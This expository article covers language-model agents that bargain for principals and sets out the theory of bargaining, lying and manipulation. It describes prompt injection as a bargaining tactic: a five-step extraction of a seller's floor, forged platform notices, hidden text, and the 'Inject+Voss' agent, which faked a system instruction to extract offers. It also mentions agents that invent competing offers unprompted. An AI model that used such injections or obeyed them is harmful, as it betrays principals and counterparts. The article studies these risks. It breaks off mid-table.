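# Manipulation and injected instructions between negotiating language-model agents

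## How language-model agents bargain

A negotiating agent is a language model that bargains on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. It exchanges written messages with another party, called its counterpart, makes and answers offers, and can commit its principal to a price or a contract. The counterpart may be a human or a second agent with its own principal. Software has traded by fixed rules for decades, but language models allow it to bargain in ordinary prose, over anything words can describe, with no protocol agreed beforehand.

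### Where agents bargain today

Purchasing departments were early users of negotiating chatbots. At the end of 2021, Walmart began using a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate with human salespeople over supplier contracts too small to be worth a buyer's time. Walmart claimed that it reached deals with about 68 percent of the suppliers it approached and saved an average of 3 percent, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech article from April 2023 that relays Bloomberg's reporting.

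The business has grown since, according mostly to the companies that sell the agents. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites a claim on Pactum's website that the company's bots have extended payment terms across thousands of Walmart suppliers. It also describes Gain, a rival from Tel Aviv whose agent "Natalie" negotiates with vendors. Pactum (2026) says its customers include more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises, among them the drug maker AstraZeneca. None of these figures shows how often the supplier also used an agent.

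Shopping agents are closer to ordinary consumers' experience, but the largest recent example involves little haggling. In October 2026 Walmart announced a gateway through which assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Muse can search its stock and complete purchases. *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (The Indian Express) reports that customers will be able to set a spending limit for an agent or approve each transaction. *US$ 5 trilhões em jogo* (Exame, 2026) reports that agents get the same prices as human customers, which suggests that they buy rather than bargain. Amazon, by contrast, sued Perplexity in November 2025 to keep that company's shopping agent out of its store, and has since won a preliminary injunction.

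Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded real goods for both buyers and sellers. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees an agent each and $100 to spend, and for a week the agents traded the employees' belongings on the office messaging system. In the run whose deals were carried out, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, and they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human approval. Some of the bargaining was about time rather than money. One agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, another accepted, and the two arranged an outing that their principals went through with. The participants were colleagues trading in good humour, and Anthropic had not set up the market to be especially competitive, so a supplier with a quarterly target might behave differently.

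### What an agent consists of

An agent has four parts: a model, a system prompt, a running transcript and a short list of actions.

A negotiating agent is usually a general-purpose model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Its system prompt, the instructions it receives before the conversation starts, makes it a buyer or a seller. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the prompt template for AgenticPay, their collection of 160 simulated negotiations over shop goods, taxi rides, meals and flats. The seller's prompt opens with a role, "a seller trying to maximize profit while being reasonable". It describes the product, gives the lowest acceptable price with an order never to reveal it, assigns weights to other terms such as delivery and returns, and specifies the format for offers. The buyer's prompt has nearly the same structure, but gives a highest acceptable price instead.

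Principals do not have to write the system prompt themselves. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they would pay and how they liked to negotiate, and the answers became that person's system prompt. One employee's agent played an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, at the employee's request. In other settings, two parties write the prompt. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition at MIT in which 253 entrants wrote instructions for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The organisers merged each entry with standard instructions about the exercise, including a reminder that the agent could walk away.

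At every turn, software gives the model its instructions and the transcript so far, which serves as the agent's memory of the conversation. The model then writes the next message. In AgenticPay, each message contains a plain-language passage and a completed contract form that a program reads. The deal closes when both sides submit the same contract and fails if 20 rounds pass without a match.

Before each message, an AgenticPay agent privately writes down its estimate of the other side's limit, its guess at the other side's tactic, and its own plan. This is a chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. AgenticPay's software removes it before the counterpart sees the message. Not every system does this, and the winner of the MIT competition wrote safeguards into the prompt to keep such reasoning from the other side.

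An agent can make an offer, accept one, or walk away. A price limit is of little use to an agent that cannot walk away. Software around the agent can help enforce the limit, as AgenticPay does by voiding any deal that leaves either party with a loss. But AgenticPay does not stop an agent from selling for $61 what would have sold for $80, or from revealing its own limit. To prevent those mistakes, the principal depends on how the model handles a few sentences in its prompt.

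### Bargaining over one price

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60 for a chair, and a buyer will pay no more than $100. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal. The range from $60 to $100 is the bargaining range, which negotiation teachers also call the zone of possible agreement. Its width, $40, is the surplus, the total gain from a sale that the two can divide.

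Reservation prices come largely from outside options, meaning whatever a party can do if the talks fail. The seller's floor may be $60 because another dealer has offered that much. If that dealer raises the offer to $75, the floor also rises to $75 and the surplus shrinks to $25. Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, in its *reservation point* pages, advises negotiators to work out their own best alternative, target and reservation point, and then to estimate the counterpart's. The second step is harder because the counterpart has good reason to keep its figures private.

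At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. These gains always add up to $40, so the price only determines how the $40 is split. At $80, each side gains $20.

If the buyer learns that the seller's floor is $60, it can offer $60, or a dollar more to give the seller some reason to agree, and refuse to move. The seller must then choose between that offer and no sale. If the seller accepts $60, the buyer takes the entire $40 surplus and the seller gains nothing over its outside option. Compared with an even split, $20 has moved from the seller's principal to the buyer's, though the surplus is unchanged. The seller may not give in, since it can also hold out if it suspects the buyer would go higher, but the buyer still knows exactly how low it can safely push the price. If the seller had learned the buyer's $100 ceiling instead, it could have used the same tactic to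 push the price up toward $100.

Value claiming means taking a larger share of a given surplus. When price is the only issue and a deal is within reach, the parties can bargain only over how to split that surplus.

### Bargaining over several issues

Most contracts contain more than a price, and the extra terms can make the surplus itself larger. That is value creation. Liu and colleagues put it in a pair of formulas, which in simplified form read:

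buyer's gain = *V* − *p* + *b*(*T*)

seller's gain = *p* − *C* + *s*(*T*)

Here *V* is what the product is worth to the buyer, and *C* is what it costs the seller to part with it. *T* stands for all the terms other than price, and *b*(*T*) and *s*(*T*) are what those terms are worth to the buyer and the seller, negative where they are a burden. Adding the two lines gives *V* − *C* + *b*(*T*) + *s*(*T*). The price cancels, so only the other terms can change the joint gain, which grows whenever a term is worth more to one side than it costs the other.

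In the earlier chair example, next-day delivery is worth $15 to the buyer and costs the seller $5. A right to return the chair is worth $4 to the buyer but would cost the seller $12.

| Contract | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80, chair only | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| $80, with delivery | $15 | $35 | $50 |
| $90, with delivery | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| $90, with delivery and returns | $13 | $29 | $42 |

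Both parties do better at $90 with delivery than at $80 without it. The buyer gives up the right of return and pays $10 more, and the seller takes on the delivery. Negotiation scholars call this exchange of concessions across issues log-rolling. The MIT competition tested it in negotiations between a landlord and a tenant over a lease, and between a recruiter and a job candidate over terms of employment. The competition also included a negotiation over only the price of a chair.

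Agents built on fairly recent models reach agreement easily, but their deals capture much less value than they could. Liu and colleagues ran AgenticPay with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two smaller open models. Depending on the model, 0.6 to 8.2 percent of negotiations ran out of time, and talks lasted three to seven rounds on average. The agents' contracts left roughly 33 to 43 percent of the available surplus unclaimed. For the chair, that would mean capturing about $28 to $34 of a possible $50. The exact percentages are particular to this benchmark because the researchers chose the weights used to calculate them, but when they rescored the same contracts under three other sets of assumptions, the results were still far below what was possible.

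Part of the difficulty is that a good trade requires some openness. The buyer needs some idea of what delivery costs the seller to offer a sensible price for it, but a seller who reveals that it costs only $5 gives the buyer information to use in arguing for a lower price.

### How satisfied the parties are

People take away more than money from a negotiation. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, asked students, members of the public and practitioners what had mattered to them in past negotiations, and had negotiation theorists sort the answers. The answers fell into four groups: feelings about the outcome, about oneself, about the process and about the relationship. Together these make up subjective value, which Curhan and colleagues measure with a questionnaire.

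The MIT competition, held in February 2025, scored agents on value claimed, value created, the number of turns they needed, and subjective value, which their counterparts rated in a questionnaire. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that the published version covered more than 180,000 negotiations. In matches between agents, the counterpart answering the questionnaire was also a language model, so its ratings are generated text and don't establish that it was satisfied. Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the agents and found a correlation of 0.54 between human and machine ratings.

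Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether one got a good price, and a principal may never notice that an agent has made concessions. Curhan and colleagues point out that a negotiator rarely finds out what the other side would have accepted, so a feeling of success is often the only feedback. In two additional runs of Anthropic's market experiment, each participant had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. Across all the runs, Opus earned its principals $2.68 more per item as a seller than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants nevertheless rated the two models' deals almost identically for fairness, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the two additional runs, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them.

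### One stream of text

A human negotiator knows which letters come from the other side. The principal's orders arrive separately, and nothing written in a letter can change who gave them. A language model's input has no such separation. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe it as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments that models process. This stream contains system instructions, earlier dialogue, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning.

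Developers divide a model's input with role tags, which mark each part as the system prompt, a user's message, or material from an outside source. The tags are also meant to set priority, with the system prompt ranked above the user's message and outside material treated as information rather than instructions. AgenticPay's seller template puts the conversation history and the seller's confidential minimum price in the same prompt.

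Labels of this kind are weaker than they look. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing language models with databases. A properly built database treats whatever a customer types into a form as data, even if it is a command, because the engine handles data and instructions differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train it to give more weight to some passages than to others, but the underlying technology has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

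Language models do not yet have a separate channel for commands, and telephone networks once had a similar problem. Voices and control signals travelled over the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that a new system in the 1980s sent the commands over their own channel, so whistling no longer worked.

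A prompt injection is text that a model receives as material to read, but that its author wrote to make the model obey it as an instruction. Many applications can limit the danger by keeping strangers' text away from the model, but a negotiating agent has to read what its counterpart writes. The agent's input contains its principal's floor alongside those messages, and the agent has the authority to accept an offer.

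## Persuading, withholding, lying and injecting told apart

Suppose the seller of the chair will accept no less than $60, and the buyer sends an agent to get the price down to $65. The seller's agent will read whatever the buyer's agent writes. The buyer's agent can use four tactics, which differ in what they change on the seller's side.

| Tactic | What the buyer's agent does | What changes in the seller's agent |
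|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Points out, truthfully, that a nearby shop sells the same chair for $70 | Its beliefs, through a true reason |
| Lying | Makes the same claim, knowing that there is no such shop | Its beliefs, through a falsehood |
| Withholding | Recognises the chair as a collector's piece and keeps quiet | Nothing: a false or incomplete belief stays in place |
| Injection | Writes text designed to work as an order to the seller's agent | Which instructions it follows |

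Persuasion can still be selfish, because the buyer's agent chooses which true things to mention and will leave out the shop that charges $95. But the seller would want its agent to know about the $70 chair, because it affects what other customers are likely to pay.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying. A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. A buyer that claims a shop sells the chair for $70, thinking it has made the shop up, has lied even if such a shop opened that morning.

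Some misleading messages contain nothing false. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering. It belongs with withholding if we classify messages by what the speaker asserts, and with lying if we classify them by what the hearer ends up believing.

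Injections can be direct or indirect. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on agents that leak information through their tools, describes direct injections as arriving in input such as a user's message, and indirect ones as sitting in a web page, email or other document that the model later reads. A counterpart's message has features of both, since it may reach the agent in the same way as a user's message but does not come from the agent's user. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) distinguishes more simply by source, treating the system's own prompt as trustworthy and anything external as untrustworthy. By that standard, an order in a counterpart's message is an injection however the message arrives.

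### Bluffing and exaggeration

A buyer with a ceiling of $100 writes that $80 is the most it can pay. It knows this is false and hopes the seller will believe it, so the bluff is a lie under the traditional definition. The philosopher Thomas Carson thinks such bluffs often aren't lies. His definition also requires the liar to warrant the statement, which means promising or guaranteeing that it is true. When two negotiators routinely misstate their limits and each knows the other does too, neither is guaranteeing that the maximum they name is true.

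American lawyers work under a rule with a similar effect. Rule 4.1(a) of the American Bar Association's model rules forbids lawyers from knowingly making "a false statement of material fact or law" to a third person. As Todd explains in an article for the D.C. Bar, an official comment exempts much of what negotiators say, because estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact. The law firm Stinson applies the comment to a lawyer who says that $12 a share is "all I will offer" while authorized to offer $15. The convention implies that nobody in the negotiation should rely on such a statement.

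Checkable facts are different. The State Bar of Arizona describes an ethics committee's opinion that sorts negotiators' statements into three groups: those about settlement intentions, those that exaggerate or belittle the strength of a legal position, and statements of fact, such as what an alternative would cost or whether a witness can testify. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) gives the example of misstating a cost that is really only $20 per employee, which is a false statement of material fact. Misstating how much insurance cover is available is another, according to *Office of the General Counsel*, an article on the same rule.

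Whether a false claim about a limit counts as a lie also depends on the audience. *VI. Negotiations Involving Tribunals and Lawyers' Associated Duty of Candor* describes a lawyer who tells a magistrate that $750,000 is the client's "top dollar" when it is not. The claim counts as a statement of fact because it is made to a magistrate, so the lawyer has lied. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* emphasizes the word "ordinarily" in the comment, so a stated limit could be a material fact even between negotiators.

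A successful bluff about a negotiator's limit gives the other side a false belief, so it counts as lying if judged by its effect. If both sides discount the stated limit, it changes no belief about the true one and works more like another offer. Exaggeration is harder to classify because it gets closer to lying as it moves from opinion to factual claim. "A lovely chair" is an opinion, "hardly used" leaves open how often the chair was used, and "never used" is a claim of fact.

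People tolerate bluffing in negotiations because they assume the listener knows the convention. A human purchasing manager who hears "my absolute maximum" assumes the real limit is somewhat higher. A model may take the figure literally, in which case the usual excuse for the bluff no longer applies.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

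The bypassing view fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message the viewer never notices makes them want a drink. Few bargaining tactics work like that, so some philosophers require only that the influence be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But most people would call a teenager's persistent nagging for a new phone manipulative, even though the teenager hides nothing.

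On the trickery view, a manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or a bad reason disguised as a good one. The invented $70 shop fits this view easily. Trickery can also work without a falsehood, by distorting attention, as when a buyer spends five messages on a real but trivial scratch so that the seller's agent loses sight of the chair's value. The view again has difficulty with nagging, and also with charm and peer pressure, since these need not trick anyone. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account of manipulation but argues that it fails.

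Those leftover cases fit the pressure view. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The doctor has neither convinced nor forced the patient, and Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation between convincing and forcing. A buyer's agent that threatens in every message to end the talks does something similar, even if the threat is real.

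Joel Rudinow defines manipulation as either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases than either idea alone, but leaves it unclear why both count as manipulation. For comparing agents, it may be enough to ask what a given message changed.

### Six test cases

A buyer can simply ask the seller's agent for its lowest acceptable price. This question falls outside all four categories, although it can cost the seller as much as any of them. It cannot be a lie because it states nothing, and it gives the agent no reason to lower the price. It is also not an injection, because the agent can recognise it as the buyer's question and decline to answer under the orders it already has. If the agent replies "$60", it has disobeyed its principal, but nobody has replaced its instructions.

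A buyer's agent lies if it invents a marketplace rule that both sides must state their limits before making offers. A human seller might fall for this too. If the buyer's agent also makes the message look like a notice from the marketplace itself, the message is both a lie and an injection, since it now uses the authority of someone the seller's agent may have to obey.

The case would be different if the rule were real. In one of Rudinow's examples, a man fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. The police officer who brings him in believes him. The psychiatrist doesn't, but hospital rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. A buyer who exploited a real disclosure rule would use the seller's agent much as this man uses the psychiatrist, without the agent believing anything false.

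An agent can read text that its principal can't see, such as white letters on a white page. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* mentions this as a way to hide an injection, and David C describes a CV with a concealed order to approve the candidate. Concealment is good evidence of bad intent, but it doesn't settle which category the text belongs to. A hidden sentence giving the true price at another shop would still be persuasion, and an order in plain view can still be an injection. Hidden text also raises a question for the hidden-influence view of manipulation, because the agent has read the text but its principal hasn't, and it is unclear which of them has to be unaware.

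A buyer who says "I won't pay more than $70" but would pay more is bluffing about their intentions. If the buyer instead says "My account can't send more than $70" and this is false, they are lying about a fact. Rule 4.1 would forbid a lawyer from telling this kind of lie, much like giving a false figure for insurance cover. The two statements may have exactly the same effect on the price.

**Silence about a defect.** The seller knows that one of the chair's legs is cracked and does not mention it. This is withholding, but philosophers disagree about whether it is also deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan accept that a person can deceive by omission, by letting someone keep a false belief. Others reply that keeping someone ignorant is different from deceiving them. Joseph Ellin's definition, reproduced in the University of Arkansas' *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberate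 withholding as deception when it misleads the other person into a false conclusion. A buyer will normally assume that a chair can bear weight, so the seller's silence is deception under Ellin's definition.

The professional rules for lawyers are more lenient. According to UT Law CLE, which offers courses for practising lawyers, lawyers generally have no duty to tell an opponent relevant facts. But they must disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it. They also must not settle a case while concealing that their client has died.

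**A refusal to state a limit.** A seller who says "I'd rather not say" also withholds a fact, but the buyer knows that the seller has a limit and is keeping it private. That makes the refusal far milder than silence about the crack, and an agent that couldn't refuse to state its limit could hardly bargain.

### Whether injection is manipulation or tampering

Lies and pressure work on people and may work on models, while injection seems to do something else. Walsh reports the MIT researchers' view that it would not work the same way on humans, who would probably recognise the request as improper. One argument for treating it separately runs as follows:

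1. Manipulation works through the target's own judgement, by giving it bad reasons or putting it under pressure.
2. Changing what a target does without giving its judgement anything to work on is tampering.
3. A successful injection gives the agent no reason to favour the counterpart, but changes whose instructions it carries out.
4. So a successful injection is closer to tampering than to manipulation.

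Massimo Renzo's account supports premise 1. He holds that manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons and leave that ability intact. But anyone who thinks that manipulation bypasses reason will reject the premise, and Shlomo Cohen may too. He holds that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating someone like a mechanism, and injection would then be close to a perfect example.

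Premise 2 draws on a distinction in the literature on deception. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain so that Ben believes there are vampires in England, many philosophers would deny that Andrew has deceived him. Andrew does deceive Ben if he writes a book of fake evidence and Ben believes it. On this view, a deceiver has to give the victim something that the victim takes as evidence. Similarly, the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation separates everyday tactics from the wholesale reprogramming of a mind discussed in debates about free will.

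The old telephone network illustrates premise 3. A caller could operate the switch by whistling its control tone, without lying or giving a reason. In the MIT competition, one entry used injected commands to extract its counterparts' limits, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe as technical rather than purely psychological exploitation. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) notes that attackers can also generate injections with optimisation procedures. These procedures search for text that produces the desired output, and that text need not contain anything like a reason.

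The main objection is that language models have no separate channel for commands, so a polite "please include delivery in your next offer" reaches the agent the same way an injected order does. Both make some replies more likely than others. If every request is partly an instruction, tampering would include ordinary conversation.

Authority depends on who is speaking. An employee hears both the boss and the customer, and doesn't conclude that the customer is in charge. Developers assign roles to the parties in a similar way. Claude's "principals", as Anthropic defines them, are Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the people who use those products. A counterpart in a negotiation is not a principal, so the agent should weigh the counterpart's request for delivery under its own principal's instructions. The request becomes an injection when its author designs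 it to displace those instructions.

This reply preserves the distinction between asking and injecting, but it weakens the case for calling injection tampering. If an injection succeeds because the agent mistakes the buyer's text for an order from its own principal, the agent resembles a clerk tricked by a forged letter from head office. David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting a security term for a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. That comparison also suggests a trick, because a confused deputy still acts on its orders but is wrong about who gave them.

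Premise 3 therefore holds for some injections and not others. An optimised string that triggers a disclosure without posing as anyone's order is close to the whistle, while a forged platform notice is closer to fraud. Other cases fall in between, where the agent recognises that the buyer wrote a command but obeys it anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded following instructions.

An agent that falls for forged notices needs a reliable way to check where text came from, but that check would do little for an agent that knowingly obeys strangers.

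### Whether a model can deceive or intend

The traditional definition of lying was written for people, and two negotiating agents fit it badly, both as speaker and as listener. The speaker must believe that its statement is false and intend the listener to accept it. The listener must be someone the speaker takes to be a person, and the encyclopedia's entry on lying excludes robots. The entry does allow that someone can lie to people through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. A buyer who orders an agent to invent a competing offer could lie to the seller in the same way, through two machines instead of one, because the buyer intends the seller to believe the offer and the seller is a person.

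The case is harder when a buyer writes only "get the best price you can" and the agent invents the competing offer unprompted. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation considers several ways to treat systems like this. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that machines manipulate. A compromise is to say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is only "manipulation-like". Michael Klenk looks instead for indifference, a lack of concern about whether the influence shows the target any real reason to act. A designer who took too little care might also be to blame.

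Some writing about manipulation between people supports that last option. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something and recklessness about the means. A principal who demands results and never checks how the agent gets them could meet that description. Rule 4.1 is narrower because it covers only statements that a lawyer knows to be false, as The Law for Lawyers Today points out. A rule with the same wording would not apply to a principal who did not know what the agent was claiming.

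Defining deception by its effects alone avoids the question of what goes on inside a model. Chisholm and Feehan come close to such a definition. In their view, deceiving includes causing a false belief, or allowing one to continue, even unintentionally. Researchers applying this to agents could look for a changed estimate or a worse price. In AgenticPay, for instance, they could compare an agent's private estimates of its counterpart's limit before and after a bluff. These written estimates can be measured, though they might not be what drives the agent's next offer.

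Such a definition also covers an agent that misleads without being told to, but it counts honest mistakes as deception. If a seller's agent describes a chair as oak because the product record is wrong, the buyer is misled just as they would be by a lie. Price is an even cruder measure. If the agent reveals the seller's lowest acceptable price, the seller loses the same amount whether an injection caused the leak or the agent answered a plain question it should have declined.

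A lie that nobody believes or an injection that the receiving agent ignores still counts as an attempt, but it leaves no false belief or worse deal to record. To count such attempts, researchers also have to compare each message with the facts and orders in the sender's own prompt. If an agent's prompt gives a ceiling of $100 and its message says that its account cannot pay more than $70, the agent has at least contradicted its own information. If nothing in the prompt told it to do so, the comparison doesn't show whether it was pursuing a better price or had made an error.

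## Injected instructions as a bargaining tactic

A buyer's agent trying to buy the chair for $65 can argue and bluff, but it can also write a message with instructions that make the seller's agent reveal the lowest price it will take, or accept a price it was told to refuse.

### From a command to a price

Take the chair again, with a floor of $60 and a ceiling of $100. An injection by the buyer goes through five steps:

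1. The seller writes the $60 floor into its agent's system prompt, because the agent can't judge an offer without it.
2. The buyer's agent sends a message that contains a command along with ordinary talk about the chair. The command may pose as a notice from the marketplace, for instance, or as a rule about how to format replies.
3. The seller's agent treats the command as binding. Its developers trained it to carry out clear requests about what to write, and the role tags that should mark this request as a stranger's are weak.
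4. The agent states its floor, or accepts the terms in the command.
5. If the buyer now has the floor, it offers $60, or a dollar more, and doesn't move.

The attempt can fail at step 3 in two ways. The seller's agent may ignore the command and go on bargaining, which leaves the buyer no worse off, or it may recognise the command as an attack and end the talks.

Step 4 is unreliable because the figure in the reply may be wrong. The seller's agent can misread its instructions or make up a number, and the buyer has no way to check. If the agent names $75 when its floor is $60, a buyer that pays $75 overpays by $15. An injection that gets the agent to offer the chair at $60 avoids this problem, because the buyer can accept the offer whether or not $60 is the floor.

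The tactic is worth more when the parties bargain over several issues. In the earlier example with delivery, a buyer that extracts both the floor and the seller's $5 delivery cost can ask for the chair, delivered, at $65, which gives the buyer the whole $50 surplus. Because the contract includes delivery, it is also better overall than the one the two agents might have reached while guarding their figures, but the seller gets none of the improvement.

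### A used car from ChatGPT

People were already trying such tricks on language models in 2023. In *Negotiating with LLMs*, Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023) describe a stand at a public event in central Europe where visitors could haggle over a used car with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Visitors were told that the car was worth between $10,000 and $50,000 and that they should pay as little as possible. The model opened at $45,000. About 60 percent of the 41 negotiations ended in a deal. Visitors broke off another 20 percent, and in the rest one side proposed to stop and the other agreed.

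Some buyers used known prompt tricks, and others fed the model misleading context. Schneider and colleagues found that such attacks could bring the price to any figure. One person who tested the game beforehand even received a payout.

The set-up made this easy because the model's instructions arrived as an ordinary chat message written from the buyer's side ("I want to buy"), which gave the model little reason to rank the seller's interests above the customer's later requests. The instructions also contained no minimum price. Buyers could therefore push the model into bad terms but had no secret limit to extract, so the study does not test how well an agent keeps such a limit secret.

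### When an injection pays

Suppose that without an injection the two agents always agree on $80, halfway between their limits. The buyer then expects a gain of $20. If it tries an injection, let *q* be the chance that it extracts the floor and buys at $60, for a gain of $40. Let *w* be the chance that the message costs it the deal, for a gain of nothing. In the remaining cases the seller's agent ignores the command and sells at $80 as before. The buyer's expected gain is

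40*q* + 20(1 − *q* − *w*) = 20 + 20*q* − 20*w*

The injection raises the buyer's expected gain when *q*, the probability of a successful extraction, is greater than *w*, the probability of losing the deal. Only the probabilities matter because the stakes are equal: a successful extraction adds $20 to what the buyer would have had anyway, and a lost deal takes $20 away.

The seller's expected gain is 20 − 20*q* − 20*w*, so it loses whether the injection works or makes the talks fail.

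| *q* | *w* | Buyer expects | Seller expects | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $26 | $6 | $32 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | $20 | $8 | $28 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | $14 | $10 | $24 |

In the second row the buyer gains $6 and the seller loses $14. The missing $8 is surplus that disappears with the failed deals.

The break-even point depends on the price the buyer would normally get, and the even split was assumed only for convenience. A buyer that would normally get the chair for $70 already gains $30, so an extraction adds only $10 while a lost deal costs $30. The injection is worthwhile for this buyer only if *q* is more than three times *w*. A buyer that would normally pay $90 would gain another $30 from an extraction and lose $10 if the deal failed, so the injection is worthwhile if *q* is more than a third of *w*. The tactic therefore suits agents that bargain badly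 by ordinary means.

Talks can also fail without any injection, and the buyer loses less when it wrecks a deal that might have fallen through anyway. If ordinary talks succeed with probability *d*, and a successful extraction always closes the deal, the condition becomes

*q* > *w* × *d* / (2 − *d*)

With *d* at 0.68, *q* needs to be only about half of *w*.

Repeat business makes injection less attractive. Suppose the buyer expects three more purchases from the same seller, each worth $20 to it, and that a seller who notices an injection never comes back. A failed injection then costs $80, and *q* has to be more than four times *w* for the injection to be worthwhile. This assumes the seller never learns of a successful extraction. If it finds out, the buyer gains $20 today but loses $60 later, and no value of *q* makes the injection worthwhile. The loss is smaller for a buyer that can turn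 to many other sellers.

### How the MIT competition worked

The MIT competition shows what happened when one entrant built an agent around an injection, though it did not measure *q* or *w*. Vaccaro and colleagues have released versions of the study that differ in size. The first, from 2025, covers 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. The later one covers 278 entrants and 180,098 negotiations, with 64,262 in a preliminary round and 115,836 in the final. The final alone is close to the earlier total, so most of the increase probably comes from adding the preliminary round. The study has now appeared in the journal PNAS, according to MIT Sloan's June 2026 press release, *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator*.

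Entrants came from LinkedIn and from negotiation courses around the world. They first tested their prompts in a practice environment where their agents bargained over a used lamp. For the preliminary round, the organisers switched to a scenario entrants hadn't seen, the sale of a used table, to see whether a prompt tuned to one situation would work in another. After getting their results, entrants had five days to revise their prompts. They could also practise on a lease, and the organisers warned them not to fit their prompts too closely to the practice cases.

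In the chair negotiation in the final, the seller could return the chair to a shop for $40 and the buyer could get a similar one for $120, so the bargaining range was $40 to $120 and the surplus was $80. In the lease and job contract negotiations, each term was worth a number of points to each side.

In the later version's final, 197 agents played 38,612 negotiations in each of the three scenarios. That is 197 times 196, so each agent apparently met every other agent twice per scenario, presumably once in each role. To check beforehand how many matches they needed, the organisers had resampled results from the preliminary round to simulate 1,000 competitions at each of several sizes. They found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough for the same prompt to win at least 95 percent of the time. Luck therefore had little to do with who won, though a different pool of opponents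 or a different model could still have produced another winner.

The ranking balanced value claimed against other measures, such as the counterpart's subjective value, so an agent could claim the most value and still not win.

### The agent that injected

One entrant named an agent "Inject+Voss" after its two tactics. According to MIT Sloan, the injection was a message resembling a system instruction that asked the counterpart to list all its planned offers, including the last, and falsely assured it that Inject+Voss would not see them. Whenever the injection failed, the agent used a tactic recommended by Chris Voss, author of the negotiation manual *Never Split the Difference*, and answered an unwelcome offer by asking how it could possibly meet those terms. The agent's creator reported working for a company that supplies AI negotiation to large corporations.

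In a published negotiation over the chair, Inject+Voss plays the seller. The buyer's agent opens with an offer of $100 and mentions that a local shop sells similar chairs for around $120. Inject+Voss sends the injection, and the buyer's agent responds with a list of offers that rises to $120. Inject+Voss accepts the last one, and the seller takes all $80 of the surplus. The buyer's principal would have kept $20 of it at the opening price, but now does no better than buying from the shop.

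The buyer's agent had already revealed its ceiling in its first message, when it mentioned the shop. The injection only turned that figure into an offer the seller could accept. This is the safer version of step 4, in which the extracted number binds the agent that states it.

Other published transcripts contain similar slips without any injection. An agent playing the seller twice reveals its floor, the $40 that the shop would give it for the chair. A buyer's agent agrees to pay $126 for a chair and a small bonus cushion, when it could have had the chair for $120. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how common such mistakes were. But if agents on this model often revealed their limits unprompted, an injection added less than the break-even calculation suggests, because that calculation assumes the counterpart otherwise keeps its limit secret.

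The transcript also doesn't show why the injection worked. The buyer's agent may have mistaken the message for a system instruction, believed the promise of secrecy, or simply answered the question it was asked.

The two versions give slightly different rankings:

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Value claimed | First | Second |
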